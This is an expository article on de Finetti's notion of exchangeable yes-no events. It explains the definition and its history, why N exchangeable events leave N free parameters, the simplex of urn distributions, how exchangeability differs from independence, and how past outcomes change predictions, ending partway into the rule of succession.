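# Exchangeable yes-no events: de Finetti's idea, its free parameters, and its use in reasoning under uncertainty

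## What does it mean for yes-no events to be exchangeable?

A set of yes-no events is exchangeable when the probability of any pattern of outcomes depends only on how many of the events occur, not on which ones. The standard example is ten tosses of an unfamiliar coin. A person who thinks the order of the tosses makes no difference gives seven heads followed by three tails the same probability as any other arrangement of seven heads and three tails. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti (1906–1985) built much of his account of learning from experience on exchangeability. It is a weaker assumption than the usual textbook one, that the tosses are independent and all have the same known chance of heads. Under exchangeability, seeing nine heads in ten tosses can lead a person to expect another.

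### Events, cells and degrees of belief

An event here is one particular thing that either happens or does not, such as heads on the fourth toss rather than heads in general. Its indicator is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The sum of the indicators of several events is the count, the number of those events that happen.

Take three events, A, B and C. Each can happen or fail, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, and N events make 2^N. Exactly one of these combinations comes true. Together they form the product partition, and each of them is a cell (de Finetti's word was "constituent"). The eight cells fall into four groups by count:

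| Count | Cells | Number of cells |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | A and B and C | 1 |
| 2 | A and B but not C; A and C but not B; B and C but not A | 3 |
| 1 | A alone; B alone; C alone | 3 |
| 0 | none of the three | 1 |

The group sizes 1, 3, 3, 1 are the binomial coefficients C(N, k), the number of ways to choose k things out of N. Once every cell has a probability, we can find the probability of any other statement about the events by adding the probabilities of the cells in which it is true. For instance, the probability of A is the sum over the four cells in which A happens.

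In de Finetti's theory, a person supplies these numbers. Her probability for A is the price at which she considers it fair to buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if A happens and nothing otherwise. Her prices are coherent if no combination of bets at those prices guarantees her a loss. Coherence requires only that the cell probabilities be nonnegative and add up to 1, so two coherent people can disagree about every cell. De Finetti (1933) used a business budget as an illustration in *On the Probability Concept*. A person planning a new firm fills the budget with figures she finds believable. If she expects conditions quite unlike those of existing firms, she relies on that expectation rather than on their records.

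The conditional probability of B given A is P(A and B) divided by P(A), provided P(A) is not zero. In betting terms, it is her fair price for a ticket on B if the seller refunds the price when A fails. Events are independent when the probability of every cell is the product of the separate probabilities of its parts. P(B given A) then equals P(B), so learning that A happened doesn't change her probability for B. Independent events that all have the same probability θ are called "independent and identically distributed", or i.i.d.

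### The definition and its history

In *La prévision*, de Finetti (1937) called a class of events "equivalent" when, for every n and r, all orders of r successes in n trials are equally probable, where a success is an event that occurs. With three events, the three sequences with two successes must have the same probability, and so must the three with one success. The definition does not relate the probabilities of sequences with different numbers of successes, so N exchangeable events still leave N numbers to choose.

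Modern textbooks usually state the same condition in terms of permutations. For variables X₁, …, Xₙ that take the values 0 and 1, Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, requires that the probability of any pattern of values stay the same when the values are permuted. This is equivalent to de Finetti's condition because two patterns with the same number of 1s are rearrangements of each other. An infinite sequence is exchangeable when every finite stretch of it is. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) describes exchangeability as order conveying no information, though the events need not come in any order in time. Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, say that the labels do not matter, which also covers three patients in three hospitals.

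Suppose the person learns that exactly k of the n events occurred. Under exchangeability, she then finds all C(n, k) patterns with that count equally probable. Zabell compares this to emptying, one ball at a time, a well-mixed urn with k balls marked 1 and n − k balls marked 0. She can hold any coherent opinion about the count, but exchangeability fixes her probabilities for which events occurred, given that count.

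De Finetti was not the first to describe exchangeable events. Cifarelli and Regazzini (1996), in *De Finetti's Contribution to Probability and Statistics*, trace the notion to Jules Haag, who presented it at the International Mathematical Congress in Toronto in August 1924. Haag's text appeared in 1928, with an incomplete proof of the representation theorem, the result that every infinite exchangeable sequence is a mixture of i.i.d. sequences. De Finetti came to the idea independently and presented it with a rigorous derivation at the next congress, in Bologna in 1928. Regazzini and Bassetti (2008), in *The unsung de Finetti's first paper about exchangeability*, point out that his short first paper on the subject already contains all his main results on exchangeable events, although his later papers are much better known. The English philosopher W. E. Johnson was also working with the notion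 in 1924, and a reviewer of *A study of some early investigations into exchangeability* notes that A. A. Chuprov had approached the finite case from 1916 onwards. The word "exchangeable" later replaced "equivalent", which was more ambiguous. Cifarelli and Regazzini leave open whether George Pólya or Maurice Fréchet proposed the new word, since de Finetti's writings support both.

### Two other ways to state the condition

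De Finetti restated his definition in two ways, and both are often easier to use than a comparison of cells.

Equivalently, events are exchangeable if, for each number h, the probability that h chosen events all occur is the same, ω_h, whichever h events are chosen. Thus ω_1 is the probability of any single event, ω_2 is the probability that both events in a given pair occur, and ω_0 = 1 by convention.

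The definition implies this. If c_k is the probability of each cell with count k, then P(A and B) = c_3 + c_2, because A and B both occur in one cell of count 3 and one of count 2. P(A and C) and P(B and C) equal the same sum, and each single event has probability c_3 + 2c_2 + c_1. The same argument works for N events, because the number of cells of count k in which h named events all occur is C(N − h, k − h), whichever events are named.

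Going back from the ω's to the cells takes subtraction. "A and B but not C" is "A and B" with the case of all three taken away, so its probability is ω_2 − ω_3, and the other two cells of count 2 give the same difference. "A alone" has probability ω_1 − 2ω_2 + ω_3, because subtracting the two pairs that include A removes the triple twice and one must put it back once. The empty cell gets 1 − 3ω_1 + 3ω_2 − ω_3. For n events, any particular pattern with r successes has probability

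ω_r − (n − r) ω_(r+1) + C(n − r, 2) ω_(r+2) − … ± ω_n,

which depends on r and n and on nothing else. Cells with equal counts therefore have equal probabilities. It also follows that any selection from a set of exchangeable events is itself exchangeable, since its ω's are the first few ω's of the larger set.

The other restatement is that after a person has observed r successes and s failures, her probability for any further event depends only on r and s. Her conditional probability of another success is the probability of the observed pattern with one more success, divided by the probability of the observed pattern. By the definition, the first probability depends only on r + 1 and s, and the second only on r and s. If she learns only the totals and not the pattern, both probabilities are multiplied by the number of possible arrangements of r successes and s failures, so the ratio is unchanged.

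To prove the converse, let p(r, s) be the probability that a further event occurs after r successes and s failures. The probability ω_h that h named events all occur is then the product p(0, 0) × p(1, 0) × … × p(h − 1, 0). Every factor is the same whichever events we name and whatever order we take them in.

This last argument works only if the predictive rule covers any further event after any selection of observed ones. A rule about the next event in one fixed order is too weak. Suppose A has probability 1/2, and B has probability 9/10 if A occurs and 3/10 if it does not. The prediction for B trivially depends only on the count so far, because there is only one earlier event. Yet "A but not B" has probability 0.05 and "B but not A" has probability 0.15, so the two events are not exchangeable. Cifarelli and Regazzini give the missing requirement, which de Finetti stated in 1952. After any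 sequence of past outcomes, a success followed by a failure must be as probable as a failure followed by a success. Fortini and Petrone set out the corresponding pair of conditions for observations of any kind.

### Three cases

The table below gives the eight cell probabilities in three situations. In all three, A, B and C each have probability 3/5.

| A | B | C | Count | Urn | Coin | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
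| yes | yes | yes | 3 | 0.100 | 0.216 | 0.384 |
| yes | yes | no | 2 | 0.200 | 0.144 | 0.096 |
| yes | no | yes | 2 | 0.200 | 0.144 | 0.036 |
| no | yes | yes | 2 | 0.200 | 0.144 | 0.096 |
| yes | no | no | 1 | 0.100 | 0.096 | 0.084 |
| no | yes | no | 1 | 0.100 | 0.096 | 0.024 |
| no | no | yes | 1 | 0.100 | 0.096 | 0.084 |
| no | no | no | 0 | 0.000 | 0.064 | 0.196 |

Suppose an urn holds three white balls and two black ones. Someone shuffles it and draws three balls without replacement, and A, B and C are the events that the first, second and third ball are white. These events are exchangeable because any two sequences with the same number of white balls have the same probability. Changing the order only rearranges the numerators in the product (white, white, black is 3/5 × 2/4 × 2/3, while black, white, white is 2/5 × 3/4 × 2/3). The events are also dependent, since after one white ball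 the probability of another falls from 3/5 to 1/2. Likewise, a person who learns only that the third ball was white should lower her probability that the first was white from 3/5 to 1/2, although the third draw cannot have influenced the first.

The coin column gives the probabilities of someone who is sure that a bent coin lands heads with probability 3/5 on each toss, independently of the other tosses. A cell with r heads has probability (3/5)^r × (2/5)^(3 − r). This depends only on r, and the same reasoning shows that i.i.d. events are always exchangeable. Independent events with different probabilities are not exchangeable. For example, heads on a fair coin and a six on a fair die are independent, but "heads and no six" is five times as probable as "a six and no heads".

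Suppose A, B and C are rain on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, and the person thinks wet weather tends to last. She gives rain a probability of 0.8 on the day after a wet day and 0.3 on the day after a dry one. The three sequences with two wet days are then not all equally probable, because a dry Tuesday between two wet days requires the weather to change twice. A and B occur together with probability 0.48, as do B and C, but A and C occur together with probability 0.42, so there is no single probability ω_2 for every pair. The number of wet days so far is also not enough to predict Wednesday's weather. After one wet day and one dry day, the probability of rain on Wednesday is 0.8 if the wet day was Tuesday and 0.3 if it was Monday.

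Checking only pairs of days would miss this failure. Two events are exchangeable exactly when they are equally probable, so every pair of days passes the test, and only the three days together fail it. Exchangeability also depends on how one phrases the events. If the third urn event is "the third ball is black" instead of "white", its probability is 2/5 while the other two have probability 3/5, so the set is no longer exchangeable, even though the urn is the same.

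### A judgement made on given information

After the shuffle, the balls in the urn may already lie in the order in which they will be drawn, but the onlookers don't know that order. If one of them glimpses a white ball on top, the three draws are no longer exchangeable for her. They remain exchangeable for everyone else, and nobody has made a mistake. Fortini and Petrone insist that exchangeability in de Finetti's work expresses the information a person has and is not a physical property of the sequence. They treat dependence the same way. Observations are dependent in a person's probabilities because she can learn something about the rest from each one, whether or not they are physically linked.

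De Finetti would not accept such a symmetry as settled just because the events are called trials of the same phenomenon, which is how people often defend it. His opponents in the 1933 paper were Richard von Mises and Erich Kamke, who defined probability as the limit that a frequency approaches in an infinite sequence of trials. De Finetti objected that changing any finite number of trials leaves the limit unchanged, so the limit has no bearing on the thousand or the million trials anyone cares about. A defender might require the events to be "of the same nature". De Finetti thought this phrase vaguer than the intuitive notion of probability it was meant to replace, and he tested it on infant mortality. His sequence lists all the children born in a country in order of birth and records whether each is alive at the age of one. These are surely events of the same nature. If mortality keeps falling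 towards zero, the limiting frequency of deaths is zero, but deaths may be common for many years, and no insurance company can ignore them. The defender could still require the probability to be constant from trial to trial, but that relies on the probability of a single trial, which the limit was supposed to define.

The births also illustrate exchangeability. Someone who knows that mortality is falling finds an early death followed by a much later survival more probable than an early survival followed by a much later death, so the long list is not exchangeable for her. She may well judge the births of a single month exchangeable. According to Cifarelli and Regazzini, de Finetti translates the idea of a phenomenon that one can observe repeatedly under homogeneous conditions into a condition on a person's probabilities. That person has to decide for herself whether the conditions are homogeneous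 enough, and in which respects.

A person who judges tosses exchangeable commits herself, before seeing any results, to treating their order as irrelevant. Suppose twenty tosses then alternate between heads and tails, starting with heads. She must give the next toss the same probability of heads as she would after any other sequence of ten heads and ten tails. Wolfgang Schwarz argues that this is wrong, because the alternating record makes heads more likely to come next. In his view, a rational person begins unsure whether she faces a stable chance process, a deterministic rule, or a process in which each outcome depends on the one before, and a mixture of those opinions is not exchangeable. If Schwarz is right, having no information about the order of the tosses is not enough to justify judging them exchangeable; she also needs a reason to think the order is irrelevant. Shuffling the results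 provides such a reason. If she receives the twenty results on thoroughly shuffled cards, a card's position gives no information about which toss it came from, so she can judge the cards exchangeable even if she suspects that the tosses followed a pattern.

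## Why do N exchangeable events leave only N free parameters?

To specify a joint opinion about N events, a person has to give a probability to each of the 2^N cells. The probabilities must add up to 1, so the others determine the last one. That leaves 2^N − 1 free parameters, the numbers she still has to choose after accounting for every constraint. Three events have seven, and twenty events have more than a million.

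If she judges the events exchangeable, cells with equal counts have equal probabilities. The count can be anything from 0 to N, so she needs only N + 1 numbers, c_0, c_1, …, c_N, where c_k is the probability of each cell with count k. There are C(N, k) of those cells, and the whole product partition must still add up to 1:

C(N, 0) c_0 + C(N, 1) c_1 + … + C(N, N) c_N = 1.

This equation determines any one of the N + 1 numbers from the others, so N of them are free. No probability can be negative, which limits the values she can choose, but she still has to choose N of them.

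We can check the result by counting the equalities that exchangeability imposes. Making all C(N, k) cells with count k equal takes C(N, k) − 1 equalities, one for each cell after the first. No equality follows from the others, because none involves cells with different counts. Summing over the N + 1 possible counts gives 2^N − (N + 1) equalities, and subtracting these from the 2^N − 1 parameters leaves N. With three events, for example, there are two equalities among the cells with count 2 and two among the cells with count 1, which leaves 7 − 4 = 3 free parameters.

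| N | Cells | Free parameters with no symmetry | Equalities imposed | Free parameters if exchangeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,023 | 1,013 | 10 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,575 | 1,048,555 | 20 |

The parameters that disappear describe which events occur once the count is known. In the rain example, the probabilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3 wet days are 0.196, 0.192, 0.228 and 0.384. Many other joint distributions have the same four probabilities, since we can divide the 0.192 among the three cells with one wet day however we like, and the 0.228 among the three cells with two. Each division has two free numbers, which makes four. *The Bernoulli structure of discrete distributions* (Fontana and Semeraro, 2024) shows that, for N events, the joint distributions with a given count distribution form a set of dimension 2^N − N − 1, the same as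 the number of equalities in the table.

Only one distribution in that set is exchangeable, the one that divides each count's probability evenly. In the rain example, it gives 0.064 to each cell with one wet day and 0.076 to each cell with two. Fontana and Semeraro also show that it has the highest entropy in the set, where entropy is a standard measure of how spread out a distribution is. If the person replaced her rain probabilities with these, she would keep her opinions about the number of wet days but lose her opinion that wet weather tends to last.

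### Three sets of coordinates

An exchangeable distribution has three convenient forms: the cell probabilities c_k, the count distribution (q_0, …, q_N), and the joint success probabilities ω_h. Here q_k is the probability that exactly k of the events occur. Each form determines the other two.

Between counts and cells, the conversion is a division. The C(N, k) cells with count k share the probability q_k equally, so

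c_k = q_k / C(N, k).

The count distribution can be any N + 1 nonnegative numbers that add up to 1. Kadane (2014) proves in *Sums of Possibly Associated Bernoulli Variables* that every such list determines exactly one exchangeable distribution. The proof divides the probability of each count equally among the sequences with that count. Judging events exchangeable therefore does not restrict a person's opinion about how many will occur.

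To get the ω's from the counts, suppose that exactly k of the N events occur. There are C(N, h) ways to name h events, and in C(k, h) of them every named event is among the k that occurred. By symmetry, the probability that h named events all occurred is C(k, h)/C(N, h). Averaging over the possible counts gives

ω_h = Σ_k q_k C(k, h)/C(N, h),

where only counts of at least h contribute. For h = 1 the fraction is k/N, so ω_1 is the expected count divided by N. Fontana and Semeraro (2021), in *Exchangeable Bernoulli distributions*, write the same fraction as C(N − h, k − h)/C(N, k), the share of the cells of count k in which the named events all occur.

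The way back from the ω's to the cells is de Finetti's alternating formula from the previous section, with n equal to N.

As an example, take three exchangeable events with count distribution (0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.2).

| k or h | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count probability q_k | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Number of cells | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Probability of each cell c_k | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1333 | 0.2 |
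| Joint success probability ω_h | 1 | 0.5667 | 0.3333 | 0.2 |

Here ω_1 = (1/3)(0.3) + (2/3)(0.4) + 0.2 = 0.5667. A given pair is certain to occur together if all three events occur, and does so with probability 1/3 if exactly two do, so ω_2 = (1/3)(0.4) + 0.2 = 0.3333. All three occur with probability ω_3 = q_3 = 0.2. The cell probabilities can be recovered from these ω values. Each cell with count 2 has probability 0.3333 − 0.2 = 0.1333, each cell with count 1 has 0.5667 − 2(0.3333) + 0.2 = 0.1, and the empty cell has 1 − 3(0.5667) + 3(0.3333) − 0.2 = 0.1. Two is the most probable count, but its probability of 0.4 is split equally among three cells, so the most probable single cell is the one in which all three events occur.

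The count distribution is usually the easiest of the three to choose, because any nonnegative numbers with sum 1 will do. The ω's need more care, because they can decrease as they should and still be incoherent. For example, if three exchangeable events each have probability 0.5, each pair 0.1, and all three together 0.05, the alternating formula gives the empty cell a probability of 1 − 1.5 + 0.3 − 0.05 = −0.25. The ω's are more convenient when the number of events changes. If we drop C from the earlier example, ω_1 and ω_2 stay at 0.5667 and 0.3333 and we delete ω_3, while the count distribution changes completely, to (0.2, 0.4667, 0.3333).

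All these conversions are linear, since they only multiply the coordinates by fixed numbers and add the results. So if we average two exchangeable distributions, the cells, counts and ω's of the result are the averages of the original ones.

### A simplex with urns at its corners

We can treat each joint distribution of N events as a point whose coordinates are its cell probabilities, so an average of two distributions lies on the straight line between them. Exchangeable distributions form a flat set, because averaging two distributions that give the same probability to all sequences with the same number of yeses produces another that does so. This set is a simplex, a shape in the series that begins with the line segment, triangle and tetrahedron. A simplex of dimension N has N + 1 corners, and each of its points is a weighted average of the corners in exactly one way. The exchangeable distributions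 of two events form a triangle, and those of three events form a tetrahedron.

At the corner numbered k, the person is certain that exactly k of the events will occur and finds all C(N, k) patterns equally probable. This is the well-mixed urn of the previous section, with k white balls and N − k black ones, drawn one by one until none are left. Kerns and Székely (2006) explain in *Definetti’s Theorem for Abstract Finite Exchangeable Sequences* why such an urn must be a corner. Suppose its distribution were an average of two exchangeable distributions, both with positive weight. Both would have to give zero probability to every count other than k, because the average does and probabilities can't be negative. Since they are exchangeable, each would also divide its probability equally among the patterns with count k, so both would equal the urn's distribution.

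The weights of the corners are the count probabilities, because only the urn with k white balls can produce the count k. For someone with the count distribution (0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.2), it is as if somebody picked one of four urns of three balls each, containing 0, 1, 2 and 3 white balls, with those probabilities and drew out all its balls at random. She need not believe the urns exist. The equivalence also gives an easy way to simulate N exchangeable events on a computer, however large N is, by drawing the count k from the count distribution and then choosing k of the N events at random to be the yes events.

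An urn's distribution is a corner only if all its balls are drawn. The urn in the previous section held three white and two black balls, but only three of the five were drawn. Its count distribution is (0, 0.3, 0.6, 0.1), which is a weighted average of the distributions for three-ball urns with one, two and three white balls. This is because we can treat the first three balls drawn from the larger urn as a small urn of uncertain composition.

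Drawing with replacement also gives a point inside the simplex. *Convex geometry of finite exchangeable laws and de Finetti style representation* (2021) gives the example of three draws with replacement from an urn with two red balls and one green. The number of red draws is 0, 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 1/27, 6/27, 12/27 and 8/27. Picking one of the four possible three-ball urns with these probabilities, then drawing all its balls without replacement, gives the same distribution. But drawing all the balls without replacement from the urn with two red and one green gives a distribution that can't be reproduced by picking among urns with any probabilities and then drawing with replacement, because it is a corner of the simplex and so is not an average of any others.

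N parameters can still be too many for a small set of data, and statisticians often choose the corner weights by a formula with fewer. Kadane uses one with two parameters, p and ν, in which q_k is proportional to

p^k (1 − p)^(N − k) C(N, k)^ν.

When ν = 1, this is the binomial distribution, the count distribution of i.i.d. events. Values of ν above 1 move probability towards the middle counts, and values below 1 move it towards 0 and N, so the events tend to happen or fail together. Kadane applied the formula to an experiment in which each of twenty pots held six soybean seedlings and an expert judged which seedlings were successful. The estimate of ν was 0.54, so seedlings in the same pot tended to succeed or fail together. Competition for nutrients would have the opposite effect, because one plant's success would make its neighbours' success less likely.

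### Fixing the common probability

Sometimes a person is sure of the probability of each event but not of how the events depend on one another. Fontana, Luciano and Semeraro (2019), in *Model Risk in Credit Risk*, study this problem for a lender with N borrowers, each of whom defaults with the same known probability p. The expected number of defaults must then be Np:

q_1 + 2q_2 + … + N q_N = Np.

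Fixing each event's probability at p adds one more linear equation, which leaves N − 1 free parameters. Geometrically, this equation cuts a flat slice through the simplex. None of the urns is a corner of the slice, except the urn with exactly Np white balls when Np is a whole number.

At most two counts are possible at each corner of the slice. To see why, suppose a distribution gives positive probability to three counts, such as 0, 1 and 3. We can move a little probability from 1 to the other two, in proportions that keep the expected count the same, and the result still belongs to the slice. We can also make the opposite move. The original distribution lies halfway between the two results, so it is not a corner. If the two possible counts are i and j, with i < Np < j, their probabilities have to be

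q_i = (j − Np)/(j − i) and q_j = (Np − i)/(j − i),

since no others give the right expected count.

In the worked example p is 0.5667 and Np is 1.7. One possible count must be 0 or 1 and the other 2 or 3, which gives four corners:

| Possible counts | Their probabilities | Probability ω_2 that a given pair occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 2 | 0.15 and 0.85 | 0.2833 |
| 0 and 3 | 0.4333 and 0.5667 | 0.5667 |
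| 1 and 2 | 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.2333 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.65 and 0.35 | 0.35 |

The slice is a four-sided figure cut from a tetrahedron. Because it has one more corner than a triangle, its points can no longer be written as weighted averages of the corners in only one way. For example, weights of about 0.23, 0.57 and 0.20 on the last three rows of the table give the count distribution (0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.2). Weights of about 0.47, 0.07 and 0.46 on the first, second and fourth rows give the same distribution.

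The corners are useful because any average over the count, such as ω_2, takes its largest and smallest values there. Three exchangeable events of probability 0.5667 can therefore have any ω_2 from 0.2333 to 0.5667 and no others. ω_2 is largest when the events either all happen or all fail, and smallest when the count stays as close as possible to its average.

Suppose a lender has 100 borrowers, each with a default probability of 0.02. Then Np is 2, and the slice has 197 corners. At one corner, exactly two borrowers always default. At another, there is a 0.98 probability that nobody defaults and a 0.02 probability that all 100 do. Each borrower's default probability is the same in both cases, so a lender who knows only that probability and judges the borrowers exchangeable can't tell the cases apart. Fontana and colleagues show that the bounds on the portfolio's Value-at-Risk, a standard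 measure of how large a loss could be at a chosen level of confidence, also lie at corners of the slice. If the lender also knows the correlation between defaults, each corner has at most three possible default counts.

The correlation can reach 1, but it can't go far below zero. Kadane gives the standard proof that the common correlation of N variables can't be below −1/(N − 1), because the variance of their sum would then be negative. For 100 borrowers the limit is −1/99, and the correlation reaches it if it is certain that exactly two will default.

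### How the set differs from independence

Ursic (2013) remarks in *Coefficients of Relation for Probabilistic Reasoning*, a note first presented in 1987, that N exchangeable events have N degrees of freedom, "exactly as with independent events". Ursic is right about the number. Someone who judges N events independent needs only their N separate probabilities and can calculate the probability of every cell by multiplication.

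Independence imposes as many constraints as exchangeability does. Events are independent when, for each selection of two or more of them, the probability that they all occur is the product of their separate probabilities. Each selection gives one equation, so there are 2^N − N − 1 equations. For three events there are four, one for each pair and one for the triple.

Independence and exchangeability both leave N free parameters, but the parameters describe different things. Someone who judges A and B independent may give them different probabilities, such as 0.9 and 0.2, but must then give "A and B" the product, 0.18. Someone who judges them exchangeable must give both the same probability, say 0.6, but may then choose any probability from 0.2 to 0.6 for "A and B". With N events, all N parameters under independence are the events' separate probabilities, whereas under exchangeability one parameter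 sets the common probability and the other N − 1 describe the dependence among the events.

| | Exchangeable events | Independent events |
|---|---|---|
| Free parameters | N | N |
| Separate probabilities | all equal | can all differ |
| Parameters for dependence | N − 1 | 0 |
| Constraints on the cells | linear (one cell equals another) | nonlinear (products of probabilities) |
| Shape of the set | flat | curved |
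| Average of two distributions in the set | always in the set | usually outside it |

Exchangeable events all have the same probability θ. If they are also independent, they are i.i.d., and the previous section showed that i.i.d. events are always exchangeable. The sets of exchangeable and independent distributions therefore intersect exactly in the i.i.d. distributions, which have one free parameter, θ. As θ goes from 0 to 1, these distributions trace a curve with ω_h = θ^h from the urn with no white balls to the urn with only white balls. *On Exchangeability in Network Models* (2017) likewise describes the surface of independence for n events as meeting the n-dimensional flat set of exchangeable distributions in a set of dimension one.

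### The tetrahedron for two events

With two events, we can picture this in three dimensions. *Finite forms of de Finetti's theorem on exchangeability* (Diaconis, 1977) compares independence and exchangeability geometrically in this way to explain why de Finetti's theorem fails for finite sequences. Two events A and B have four possible outcomes, with probabilities x for "A and B", y for "A but not B", z for "B but not A" and w for "neither". These probabilities are nonnegative and add up to 1, so the possible distributions fill a tetrahedron. At each corner, one of the four outcomes is certain.

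Exchangeability requires y = z. This equation describes a triangle that cuts the tetrahedron in half. Two of the triangle's corners are the tetrahedron's corners "A and B" and "neither". The third is the midpoint of the edge between "A but not B" and "B but not A", and represents an urn with one white and one black ball.

Independence requires xw = yz, which describes a saddle-shaped surface. It contains all four corners of the tetrahedron and four of its six edges. The two missing edges join "A and B" to "neither", where the events happen or fail together, and "A but not B" to "B but not A", where exactly one happens. *An essay on copula modelling for discrete random vectors* (2019) draws this surface inside a regular tetrahedron. The centre of the tetrahedron, where all four cells have probability 1/4, lies on the surface and represents two independent tosses of a fair coin.

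Although the surface is curved, it consists of straight lines. If we hold P(A) fixed and vary P(B), each cell probability of the independent events changes at a constant rate, so the point moves along a line. Under independence, the odds ratio xw/yz equals 1. *The Geometry of Statistical Models for Two-Way Contingency Tables* shows that the distributions sharing any other fixed odds ratio also form a surface that consists of straight lines.

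The triangle and the surface meet where y = z and xw = y². This is the i.i.d. curve, with x = θ², y = z = θ(1 − θ) and w = (1 − θ)². It is a parabola that starts at "neither", rises towards the urn with one ball of each colour and comes down to "A and B". At its highest point, θ = 1/2 and y = 1/4, which is half of y's value at the urn. In the part of the triangle between the curve and that urn, one event's occurrence makes the other less probable, while on the other side of the curve it makes the other more probable.

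The picture also shows what happens when we average two i.i.d. distributions. Suppose someone thinks a coin lands heads with probability either 0.2 or 0.8 and considers the two equally likely. The table shows her probabilities for two tosses, where A is heads on the first toss and B is heads on the second.

| Cell | θ = 0.2 | θ = 0.8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| A but not B | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
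| B but not A | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Neither | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.34 |

The average is exchangeable, because "A but not B" and "B but not A" still have the same probability. But the tosses are not independent, because heads has probability 0.5 on each toss, so independence would require "A and B" to have probability 0.25 instead of 0.34. On the triangle, the average is the midpoint of a straight line between two points of the parabola. It lies off the parabola, because such a line meets the parabola only at its ends.

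The difference of 0.09 is the variance of θ, since each possible value of θ is 0.3 from the mean of 0.5. Kerns and Székely show that the difference equals the variance of θ for any average of i.i.d. distributions. For a given θ, two events both occur with probability θ², so ω_2 is the mean of θ², while ω_1 is the mean of θ. The covariance of the two events, ω_2 − ω_1², is therefore the variance of θ, which is positive unless the person is certain of θ. So no average of i.i.d. distributions lies in the part of the triangle between the curve and the urn with one ball of each colour.

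The distribution for the urn with one white and one black ball is an average of independent distributions if A and B can have unequal probabilities. Fienberg, Rinaldo and colleagues (2007), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation in Latent Class Models For Contingency Table Data*, point out that the lines joining pairs of points on the independence surface fill the whole tetrahedron, so every joint distribution of two events is an average of two independent ones. For the urn, A is certain and B impossible in one distribution, and B is certain and A impossible in the other. The events are independent in each, because a certain event and an impossible one are always independent. Averaging the two with equal weights gives the urn's distribution, in which exactly one of the two draws is white.

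## Why can past outcomes change predictions under exchangeability but not under independence?

Someone who judges ten coin tosses independent, each with probability 1/2 of heads, still gives heads a probability of 1/2 on the tenth toss after seeing nine heads. If she judges them only exchangeable, she must give every sequence of nine heads and one tail the same probability, but she can choose how that compares with the probability of ten heads. Her prediction after nine heads depends on this comparison. The probability she gives heads on the tenth toss is 1/2 if she considers ten heads as probable as nine heads followed by a tail, and 10/11 if she considers ten heads ten times as probable.

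### The predictive formula

Suppose that r of the first n events have occurred and the other n − r have not. Let Q(r, n) be the probability she gave, before seeing anything, to exactly r successes in n trials. The C(n, r) patterns with that count share Q(r, n) equally, so the pattern she has seen had probability

Q(r, n) / C(n, r).

If the next event also occurs, she will have seen one of the C(n + 1, r + 1) patterns with r + 1 successes in n + 1 trials. That longer pattern had probability

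Q(r + 1, n + 1) / C(n + 1, r + 1).

Her conditional probability for the next event is the probability of the longer pattern divided by that of the shorter one. Since C(n + 1, r + 1) is C(n, r) multiplied by (n + 1)/(r + 1), the division gives

P(next event occurs, after r successes in n trials) = (r + 1)/(n + 1) × Q(r + 1, n + 1)/Q(r, n).

De Finetti published this formula in *La prévision*. It holds whenever Q(r, n) is positive and requires only n + 1 exchangeable events. The formula depends on the record only through r and n, and statisticians call such a summary sufficient.

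For i.i.d. events with probability θ, Q(r, n) is C(n, r) θ^r (1 − θ)^(n − r). Putting this into the formula gives a prediction of θ for every r and n. Conversely, if the prediction is the same after every record, the probability of any pattern is a product of fixed factors, so the events are i.i.d. The i.i.d. opinions are therefore the only exchangeable ones in which past outcomes never change the prediction.

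It is often easier to see what drives a prediction from the odds, the probability that the next event occurs divided by the probability that it fails. The same argument gives

odds = (r + 1)/(n − r + 1) × Q(r + 1, n + 1)/Q(r, n + 1).

The first factor depends only on the record. The second is how probable she considered r + 1 successes in n + 1 trials, relative to r successes, before any trials took place. After nine heads in nine tosses, the first factor is 10. Someone certain that the coin is fair considers nine heads in ten tosses ten times as probable as ten heads, because nine heads can come in ten orders. Her second factor is therefore 1/10, which cancels the 10 and leaves her with even odds on the next toss.

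### Three opinions about ten events

The table compares three people who judge the same ten events exchangeable and give each event a probability of 1/2. Ann is certain that the events are independent. Beth is certain that exactly five of them will occur, as if she were drawing all the balls from an urn of five white and five black balls. Clara considers every number of occurrences from 0 to 10 equally probable. All three then see the first three events occur.

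| | Ann (independent) | Beth (five of ten) | Clara (all counts equal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of each event at the start | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Probability that the first three all occur | 1/8 | 1/12 | 1/4 |
| Probability that the first four all occur | 1/16 | 1/42 | 1/5 |
| Prediction for the fourth after three successes | 1/2 | 2/7 | 4/5 |
| Expected number of successes in all ten, after three successes | 6.5 | 5 | 8.6 |

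When every observed event has occurred, the factor (r + 1)/(n + 1) is 1, so each prediction is the probability of four successes divided by the probability of three. Beth's answer also follows without the formula, since two of the seven balls left in her urn are white.

Clara's prediction changes because the first three results change her opinion about how many of the ten events will occur. Three successes in the first three trials are certain if all ten events occur and improbable if only three or four do. Her probability that all ten occur rises from 1/11 to 4/11. Her probability that exactly three occur falls from 1/11 to 1/330, because the other seven events would all have to fail. Ann also revises her expected total, but only by adding the three observed successes to the 3.5 she still expects from the other seven events.

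These people agree on the probability of each individual event and differ only in how they expect the events to occur together, which the N − 1 dependence parameters of an exchangeable opinion describe.

### The rule of succession

Clara's opinion leads to a general rule. If all N + 1 counts of N exchangeable events are equally probable, then all N counts of any N − 1 of those events are equally probable too. If we leave out one event, the remaining events have count k when the full count is k and the omitted event fails, or when the full count is k + 1 and the omitted event occurs. By symmetry, the omitted event fails with probability (N − k)/N if the full count is k, and occurs with probability (k + 1)/N if the full count is k + 1. Each full count has probability 1/(N + 1), so the remaining events have count k with probability [(N − k)/N + (k + 1)/N]/(N + 1) = 1/N, for every k.

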